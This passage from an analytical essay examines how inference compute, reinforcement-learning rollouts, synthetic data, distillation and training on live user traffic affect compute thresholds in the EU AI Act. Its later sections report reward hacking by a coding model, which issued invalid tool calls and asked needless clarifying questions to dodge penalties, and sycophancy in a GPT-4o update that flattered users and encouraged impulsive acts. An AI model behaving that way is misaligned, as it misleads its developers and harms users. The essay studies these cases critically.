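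The method makes the flattening look somewhat more certain than it is. The ten best results in each band come from different models than the ten best in the next, so the curve doesn't show how any single model improves with longer reasoning. A model that uses very many tokens on an ordinary exam question may just be inefficient. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that the data leave out repeated sampling, the method that could replace the most training compute in the 2023 estimates.

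The analysis then groups models by training compute. The more heavily trained group scores higher at any given number of tokens, but less heavily trained models can catch up by using more tokens. The post gives figures for one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reach 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP need 1.6 million.

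The post calls this gap 1.4 orders of magnitude and uses the figure as its main estimate of the exchange rate. But dividing 1.6 million tokens by 111,300 gives a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 would be a factor of 25. Both figures fit the older rule that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes "somewhat more than" one order of magnitude of inference compute. The corrected figure is worse for thresholds, because less inference compute would offset a tenfold cut in training compute.

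Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it does less arithmetic per token. If it has a third of the parameters, using 14.4 times as many tokens takes only about five times as much computation.

A score of 70% is no longer very demanding. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 65% for experts with doctorates and 96.3% for the best model. We can't infer from the exchange rate at 70% how much test-time compute a less heavily trained model would need to reach 90%, or whether it could reach 90% at all. The training figures are also uncertain because most companies don't publish them.

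The post's cleanest comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but the benefit of extra reasoning varied a lot. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more on the harder benchmarks, perhaps because the smaller one can already do well on easy tasks with enough reasoning.

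The post concludes from this that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", but the comparison suggests the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each additional token on hard tasks, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them. The smaller model comes closest to replacing the larger one on easier tasks, which are presumably less dangerous. The comparison covers only two models and two effort settings, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

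How reassuring this is depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, Ruiloba Portilla's results are reassuring, because more inference improves every model and the heavily trained ones remain the most capable. That ranking is irrelevant if the threshold is meant to identify models that can do a particular dangerous thing. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can help someone build a weapon after a long enough chain of reasoning is dangerous regardless of what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do.

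### Agents with millions of tokens

Exam questions are a poor test of how much inference compute a model can use because they give it a limited amount to think about, whereas an agent that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages can keep finding new things to do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has run agents with much larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. They also drew on earlier cybersecurity tests with up to 100 million tokens. The institute allowed 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, whereas published results typically allow about 64,000.

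The set-up was deliberately simple. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the older part. The model could submit an answer up to 999 times. In one version of the experiment, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other, only confirmation that the software had saved the answer.

Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Gains were weaker on others. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. Some flat curves in the public data could have the same cause, which is one reason to test a model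 at several budgets.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The exam results overstate what a user could achieve, because someone with a new scientific question has nobody to tell the model hundreds of times that its answer is wrong. The feedback in the cybersecurity tests was closer to real conditions, because it showed only whether the model had completed the task.

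This evidence suggests that agents can benefit from more inference compute than exam results imply, and that the useful amount grows with each model generation. It doesn't show how much training compute inference can replace, because the companies haven't published the training compute of the models involved.

Even so, each further gain takes more compute. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe a pattern in which an agent's success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of its token budget. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds ten percentage points, adding another ten requires a budget of 100 million. They trace this pattern to individual tasks, each of which an agent tends to become able to solve within a fairly narrow range of budgets, so a larger budget mostly lets it solve new tasks.

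*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings to compare long agent sessions with plain repeated sampling. Repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because someone who draws ten times as many samples as a rival has ten-to-one odds of holding the best one, and those odds correspond to a 400-point lead. At small budgets, several of the agents improved faster than this. After a while they all slowed down, and past a certain point the developer would do better to start new sessions than to continue an old one.

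### When the saving runs out

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every query. Even if a little extra compute per query can replace a lot of training compute, the trade can therefore cost more overall once the model answers enough queries.

Suppose a developer can train a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP, or one with 30 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁴. The smaller run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays well below the EU's threshold. Suppose also that the GPQA figures apply, so that the small model needs 1.6 million tokens to match what the large one does with 111,300. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the work costs:

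- small model: 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10⁶) = 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- large model: 2 × 10¹¹ × 111,300 = 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The small model uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more per query. After roughly 120 million such queries, the extra inference compute equals the training compute the developer saved.

These queries are very long, though. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts cover a complete run of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A query of 1.6 million tokens is therefore more like a long job for an agent than a question to a chatbot. If Artificial Analysis asked each question once, the small model used about 8,100 tokens per question and the large one about 560. The extra compute per question is then only 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the saving lasts for about 24 billion questions.

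A service that answers a billion hard questions a day would reach that number in under a month. One that runs a million long agent jobs a day would use up its saving in four months. The calculation leaves out the compute used for attention and for reading input text. Including both would probably shorten the time for the long jobs.

A company that serves many users has good reason to use more compute on training so that it needs less for each query. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute, the developer can use 10 units on each instead, which reduces the total from 101 to 20 with the same performance. In general, total compute is lowest when it is split roughly evenly between training and inference, unless the exchange rate between them is very lopsided.

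A model that is cheaper per token can cost more per completed task. *OpenRUA* (2026) had language models control robots and measured the cost of each success. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was the cheapest per token of the three Anthropic models compared, but it succeeded in only 24% of attempts and typically took 301 turns, so each success cost $93.30. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 75% of attempts, with a median of 73 turns, and each success cost $11.20. We don't know how much compute was used to train either model, and better training methods may explain part of the gap. At these prices, though, a customer with many robots would choose Fable 5.1.

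A developer that knows in advance it will sample heavily can shift the balance between training and inference compute somewhat. Roberts and colleagues added the compute for k attempts, 2 × parameters × k for each token, to the usual calculation of how large a model to train. The compute for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for 140 passes through a 500-million-parameter model. When they optimised training and inference together, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the standard 20 or so tokens per parameter. They tested this on models with fewer than a billion parameters and on simple tasks, so it may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a developer could stay under a training-compute threshold and still get a model suited to heavy inference.

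Somebody who needs only a few answers will spend far less on the extra inference than they save on training. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the smaller run in the example saves about $6 million, while a thousand of the long queries would add about $50. Inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, but even at ten times the price, those queries would add only about $500.

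The same is true at the much higher factor in Ord's example. If the 30-billion-parameter model gets 10,000 times the tokens of a 1,000-token answer, it can use 10 million on one question, which is within the range the UK institute has already tried. A thousand such questions take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it took to train the model. The plateaus make it doubtful that the answers would be as good as those of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but the cost wouldn't stop anyone from trying. That cost is also likely to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in response to Ord that the price of reaching a given level of ability drops rapidly.

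A training threshold is therefore better at catching a company that wants to serve millions of people than a model that a few people will run with a lot of inference compute. The GovAI version of Ord's argument covers the second case. Someone who steals a model's weights to get information for a chemical or biological weapon doesn't need to run the model at scale and only needs it to do well on a handful of tasks. With enough inference, more models are good enough for that, and some of them may have been trained with too little compute to reach a threshold. The same applies to someone who downloads published weights instead of stealing them.

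## Inference inside training: reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Developers also run models at very large scale before release to produce the material a model learns from. As with algorithmic progress, any ability gained this way is in the weights before release, so testers can find it then. Calculating a model's total training compute is the harder problem, because it is no longer obvious which computation to count toward which model.

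### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer wants to make a model better at mathematics. The training program picks a batch of problems and has the model attempt each one several times. Each attempt is called a rollout. With 500 problems and eight attempts at each, one cycle produces 4,000 rollouts, and a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens in each.

The program then scores the rollouts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes several ways to do this. For mathematics, software compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so a second language model reads the reply and scores it between 0 and 1, which takes more inference.

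Next, the program compares each rollout with the others for the same problem:

- advantage = score of the rollout − average score for that problem

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. A backward pass computes weight changes that make the model more likely to write the tokens in the right attempts and less likely to write those in the wrong ones. The program sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

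If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though they took as much compute as any others. Ai2's software discards such groups and generates others until the batch is full. Rollouts also go out of date as training changes the model's weights, so reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new ones, whereas pre-training can use a fixed collection of text.

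### How much of the work is inference

Generating rollouts often takes more than half the time in each reinforcement learning cycle. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own tests, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of thought. *Seer* (2025) reports 63% to 87% across three production workloads.

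In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to build Olmo 3. Rollouts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version. The chips that updated the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

The *Olmo 3* report estimates that reinforcement learning used about 5 times as much compute for inference as for training with the larger model, and about 14 times as much with the 7-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, seven servers generated rollouts and two servers trained for a quarter of the time, which gives the ratio of 14. For the larger model, 20 servers generated rollouts and eight trained. The same calculation gives a ratio of 10, so the report's figure of 5 may be too low.

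These are all shares of time, energy or chips, whereas the laws measure compute in FLOP. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the program trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP, even where it uses most of the electricity. If the program discards half of its rollouts, generation's share rises to 40%. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

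The totals are growing, though. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a campaign that could use up to 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for training, and that produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and learning from them would add about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of pre-training. Agents that work through many steps can write far more, and at 100,000 tokens per rollout the addition would be more than half of pre-training. The usual share for fine-tuning was about 1% when Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the compute count.

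In these systems the weights can change between tokens of the same answer. Reflection AI's inference chips load new weights while rollouts are in progress, so several versions of the model may write parts of the same rollout. Ai2 does this too, and found that it made generation up to four times faster with no loss of accuracy. Changing the weights mid-answer makes little difference to a test before release, since the developer still ends up with a single checkpoint.

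It could matter more to anyone trying to measure a training run from outside. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding model that went through the same cycle, with another company, Fireworks AI, running the inference. Fireworks used clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster and downloaded each new set of weights from cloud storage. Morrison and colleagues call this kind of work "functionally identical" to serving a model at scale. A cloud company that hosts only the inference may therefore be unable to tell from the workload that it is helping to train a model.

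### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also have a model write training material in advance and store it as a dataset, known as synthetic data. To teach Olmo 3 to reason, Ai2 assembled about 2.3 million examples, most of them with chains of thought written by two other companies' open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Some of the examples came from existing public datasets. For one set of programming problems, Ai2 had QwQ-32B write up to 16 solutions to each problem and kept those that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

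Generating synthetic data can take as much energy as training the model. Morrison and colleagues report about 4.9 million chip-hours for Olmo 3's synthetic data and 1.49 million for all the final training runs. The hours aren't comparable because the chip types differed, but the estimated carbon emissions are close, at 675 tonnes for the data and 647 for the final runs.

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). The student can imitate the teacher's text, as Olmo 3 did, but it learns more from each token if it is also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. Reflection AI trained two specialist versions of Beam, one for reasoning and agent work and one for conversation and safety, then used an earlier checkpoint as the student. The student generated a rollout, the teacher for that type of task gave its probabilities for every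 possible next token, and the training program moved the student's probabilities towards them. The student scored 90.0% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as its teacher's 90.2%, and 67.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, higher than the teacher's 62.2%.

Training a model on text from a stronger model doesn't always improve it. When Ai2 further trained a development version of Olmo 3 on text from Qwen3 32B, which scored well above it, Olmo 3's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Ai2 then paired the same text with bad answers from a tiny model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer Qwen3's text, which raised its score to 72.9. Ai2 suspects that Olmo 3 had already learned from better examples and had nothing left to gain from imitation, but could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers.

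### Amplify, distil, repeat

Ord also describes a scenario in which developers use test-time compute during training, not just after release. A developer gives a model a lot of test-time compute, which improves its answers, and trains a successor to give those answers quickly. The developer then gives the successor the same extra compute and trains the next model on its even better answers. This process is called iterated distillation and amplification, and Ord considers it a possible form of recursive self-improvement.

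DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, starting from a network with random weights. Two copies of the network, both using search, played 25,000 games against each other. The training program then adjusted the network to predict the moves that search had favoured and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of search stronger. Within 72 hours the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Improvement stopped when the network could no longer get better at predicting the moves that search would favour.

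With a language model, long reasoning would replace search. Ord says it is "not at all clear" that this would work. The process might level off quickly, need a larger model at every step, or take years of engineering. Go also has rules that determine the winner, while software can check a language model's answers only in fields such as mathematics and programming. For other subjects, Ord suggests having a model write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep the best, but this works only if a model can recognise the best.

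Ordinary reinforcement learning is already a small version of this process. Eight attempts and a checker give better results than one attempt, and the update trains the model to do in one attempt what used to take several. Some researchers argue that this only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, improvement would stop once the model solved all of those on the first try. Cursor checked for this in Composer 2 and found that both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose throughout training. This is evidence against an early plateau, at least for one model on programming tasks.

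Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the larger process in public data and found two trends that would make it easier. One is that models are getting smaller for the amount of compute used to train them. For a given amount of training compute, one model size gives the lowest loss, known as Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. Relative to that size, models shrink by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months. Smaller models need less compute to generate synthetic data.

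The other trend is the falling cost of running a fixed set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median of about 73-fold a year, though that number is rough. An average that gives more weight to the better-fitting trends is 32,000-fold, mostly because of one outlier, OpenAI's expensive o1, and 27-fold without it. Even at 27-fold, a developer who could afford a million long solutions last year could afford 27 million of similar quality now.

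Neither trend shows that anyone is running the process. Companies with many customers want small, cheap models anyway, and price cuts also reflect better chips and competition. Ruiloba Portilla writes that the preconditions are in place but acknowledges that the loop is "not directly observable from this data." Published reports describe single steps, such as Reflection AI distilling its two specialists into one model, but not a long series of steps in which each model clearly surpasses the last.

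### What counts towards the EU total

Ord expected this use of inference to count towards the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but thought a company could still get far ahead in private because oversight would begin only at deployment. Five months later, the European Commission published the rules that determine whether it counts, in the annex to its guidelines.

The annex starts from recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles. Under the recital, the total includes computation for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic data. The Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

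The words "prior to deployment" seem to exclude the reasoning a model does for its users, which the rule might otherwise cover because longer reasoning makes a model more capable. They fit less well with the Commission's view that updates after release belong to the same model and add to its total, although the word "includes" leaves room for counting those updates. They are also hard to apply to a company that trains on answers its model gave to paying customers, because the model produced those answers after deployment and for another purpose.

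The compute used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but they are private data that a model generates for training, so the same rule should cover them, including the groups that the software discards. Compute for synthetic data doesn't count towards the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, which includes only computation that directly contributes to changing the weights.

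The Commission also lists computation that providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training the parent model in distillation
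- training reward models and other auxiliary models

The fourth item leaves a large gap because it includes the compute used to run a private teacher to write data, but not the compute used to train that teacher. On a literal reading, the reinforcement learning that produced Beam's two specialists doesn't count toward the released model's total, because the specialists were its teachers. If Reflection AI had instead averaged the specialists' weights, their training would have counted, since the annex includes the compute behind any weights that a developer merges. On the same reading, if each model in Ord's scenario is a new student, its total includes its own training and the inference that produced its training data, but not the training of the models before it.

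The rule on public data can make an even bigger difference. Suppose two developers each pre-train a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, then train it on the best 1 trillion tokens from a 10-trillion-token collection of worked solutions. Developer A generates the collection with its own private 500-billion-parameter model. Developer B downloads a collection of the same size and quality that another company generated with a similar model and published.

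| Computation | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 10 trillion tokens of solutions | 10²⁵ | Not counted |
| Training on the best 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Countable total, in FLOP | 1.38 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

The two models should be about equally capable, but A has to notify the Commission and B doesn't. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, but the lowest figure A could report is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, which still requires notification. If the Commission took its own wording literally, A could bring its total down to B's by publishing its collection, without changing the model. Having to give competitors something valuable would probably discourage this more than the rule itself does.

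Neither developer's total includes the compute used to train the 500-billion-parameter teacher. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times A's total.

California's definition doesn't mention generating data. Rollouts presumably count under it as part of reinforcement learning, but it is less clear whether a synthetic dataset counts.

### Can developers keep track of it?

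A month before the guidelines came out, the position paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called for removing the synthetic-data requirement. The paper doesn't name its author, but the German parliament's lobbying register lists it under Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry on June 23, 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Microsoft argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix and that it is "technically infeasible to isolate compute used for portions of a dataset".

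The Commission's rule mostly avoids this problem because it counts discarded samples too. A developer doesn't have to trace which parts of a dataset survived, only add up the compute for the jobs that produced it. Morrison and colleagues did much the same for Olmo 3 when they reported chip-hours for data generation separately. In its paper, Microsoft calls training compute a "readily trackable metric" and says providers will have to track it anyway. It also asks for the threshold to rise to 10²⁶, so the company would have had less compute to count towards a higher limit.

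Microsoft has a better case when the data comes from outside. A developer that buys a dataset, or pays to use another company's model, usually doesn't know how many parameters the model that generated the data has, and so can't apply the 2-FLOP formula. Ai2 was in this position with the tests that GPT-4.1 wrote. The 30% margin doesn't help much if the estimate of the model's size could be off by a factor of ten. A developer may also use one dataset for five models, and the annex doesn't specify whether each model's total should include all of the compute used to generate the dataset or a fifth of it.

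The exemption for failed experiments is also hard to apply. A developer must count the 90 rejected samples from a dataset it uses, but not the samples from a dataset it abandons. If it tries ten ways of writing solutions and takes a few from each, it has to decide whether it made one dataset or ran several failed experiments, and it has a reason to choose the second answer, which lowers its compute total. These problems justify standard estimates for outside data and a clearer definition of a failed experiment, but not dropping the requirement, because a developer could then move more of its training compute into private synthetic data and leave it out of the total.

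## Training on live user traffic

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer runs its model on practice tasks to produce rollouts. A company with enough customers can train on their requests instead, because customers give the model real tasks and react to the results. The same forward pass then answers a paying user and produces training data, and whether it counts as inference or training depends on what the company does with the output afterwards.

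### A new version every five hours

Cursor, the company behind the Composer coding model, makes software in which AI agents write code for programmers. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer on deployment traffic: the requests, outputs and user reactions that arise while a model is in use. Cursor had already used this method on its autocomplete feature, Tab. One cycle works like this:

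1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and records how they respond to its work.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the reactions into rewards.
3. The training program works out from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights, and changes them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse than the last one.
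5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the updates go into a shared model, one programmer's reactions slightly change the model that others use.

Cursor trains on live user traffic because it can simulate a programmer's computer much better than it can simulate the programmer. For the main reinforcement learning run of Composer 2, Cursor built close copies of real coding sessions, with the same tools as the product. But a simulated user is another model with its own errors, which live traffic avoids.

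The speed also has a technical purpose. Rewards from live users are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches, and it wants each batch to contain reactions to the version it is updating. Training on reactions to older versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs, with users returning every few hours or less often. If a job takes ten hours and a training cycle takes five, the user will be reacting to a version that is two updates old.

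Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how many cycles produced them. Kept edits and complaints are also probably close to what the reward measures, so the results mainly show that the training did what Cursor designed it to do.

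The tests before each release have to fit into the same five hours. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's engineers, which measures code quality, efficiency and behaviour as well as correctness. Companion tests for Composer 2 check, for example, whether the model follows instructions and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. All of these tests measure how good Composer is as a coding tool. Jackson and colleagues don't mention any test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into other people's systems.

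### How Composer gamed the reward

Reinforcement learning often produces a model that scores well in a way the developer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues consider this a bigger risk with live traffic, because the model can learn to exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. They describe two cases.

Composer works by issuing tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid tool call. A failed attempt could therefore earn a negative reward unless it contained an invalid call. Training made Composer more likely to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and scoring them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

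In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, since requests are often ambiguous. But nothing in the reward function reversed the trend, so without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor caught this through its own monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

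Jackson and colleagues nevertheless argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want to get their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

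That "if" is the weak point, because reward hacking happens when the reward differs from what users want. There is no evidence that users exposed the problem in either of Cursor's cases. Users were presumably unhappy with the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples before they could affect training. Each clarifying question may have seemed reasonable to the user who received it, and the problem became clear only across many sessions. Users also won't complain about things they like or never notice. Someone who asks for help with malicious software will be pleased if the model complies, and code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a codebase for years.

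Training a shared model on live traffic also lets users affect one another. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which quickly got worse because of feedback from its users, and warns of poisoning attacks, in which a small malicious intervention does a lot of damage. Cursor's large batches dilute any one person's reactions, but a coordinated group might have more influence.

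### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that showed how rewarding user approval can make a model worse. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes in an update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may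 exploit quirks in their human evaluators instead of giving better answers. On that description, sycophancy is a kind of reward hacking that users encourage.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

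Feedback from real users helped expose the problem, as Jackson and colleagues would expect, but only after the update had reached everyone. The A/B test had been misleading because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. User approval may be less misleading in coding, since a program that doesn't run annoys its user immediately, whereas someone who gets bad advice may be happy with it for a long time.

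OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Afterwards, it decided that behaviour problems such as deception could block a launch, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, about one every ten weeks. With a five-hour cycle, it could have released another nine versions between that Friday and Sunday, each trained partly on reactions to a sycophantic model. It could also have released a correction sooner, but only after working out which recent version was safe to return to.

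Cursor has shown that a company can update a shared commercial model several times a day. That isn't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do the same with their main models, but other companies can build similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source training framework, describes a module that collects users' accept-or-reject reactions to a deployed code-completion agent and uses them to update the agent's weights.

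### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Cursor's case raises a legal question that OpenAI's doesn't, because Cursor starts from another company's model. It made Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5.

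The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission proposes that it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk.

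The new provider's duties apply only to the modification, and include documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version does too. In that case, the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself, since the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

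If a modification stays below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible for a version it didn't make. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this from the fact that the guidelines don't address the question, and notes that the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider anything.

Orrick sees an exception when a company sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. On that reading, Cursor may already be a provider because it sells the model as Composer, regardless of how much compute it has used. Hacker and Holweg also think branding can make a company a provider, but they would let the company avoid this by using an invented name that doesn't suggest the company helped develop the model.

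All of this assumes that a coding model is general-purpose. In a preliminary paper, the Commission considered models that can only write code too narrow to qualify as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg objected that code is used in every sector, from finance to defence. The final guidelines treat code as text and don't list coding among their examples of narrow tasks.

### Do small updates add up?

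Consider a hypothetical company that builds on another developer's model and trains it on live traffic. The original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and has 32 billion active parameters. Every five hours, the company updates the weights on 5 billion tokens of traffic. By the 6PD formula:

- one update = 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- one-third of the original training compute = 10²⁴ FLOP
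- updates needed to reach one-third = 10²⁴ ÷ (9.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1,040, or 217 days

If the compute used to serve the tokens also counts, each update adds another 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the company reaches one-third after about 780 updates, or 163 days. The longer period probably applies, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computation that directly changes the weights.

Each update uses about a thousandth of the compute needed to cross the threshold. If the Commission considers every update separately, the company will never become a provider under this test. If it adds them together, the company will become one in about seven months.

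Training compute from an original provider's later updates clearly adds to one running total, but the one-third test doesn't apply to original providers, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. For downstream companies, the guidelines refer only to "the modification", and Orrick finds no rule on whether successive modifications add up. Orrick still advises companies to track the total, because the guidelines treat responsibility as lasting throughout a model's lifecycle and measure training compute cumulatively.

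Adding the updates together makes more sense. The European Commission chose one-third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, and the weights after 1,040 updates are the same whether the company calls them one modification or 1,040. If each update counted separately, any company could avoid the rule by training in instalments. The main argument against adding them together is that the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, which fits poorly with a rule that would eventually apply to routine updates.

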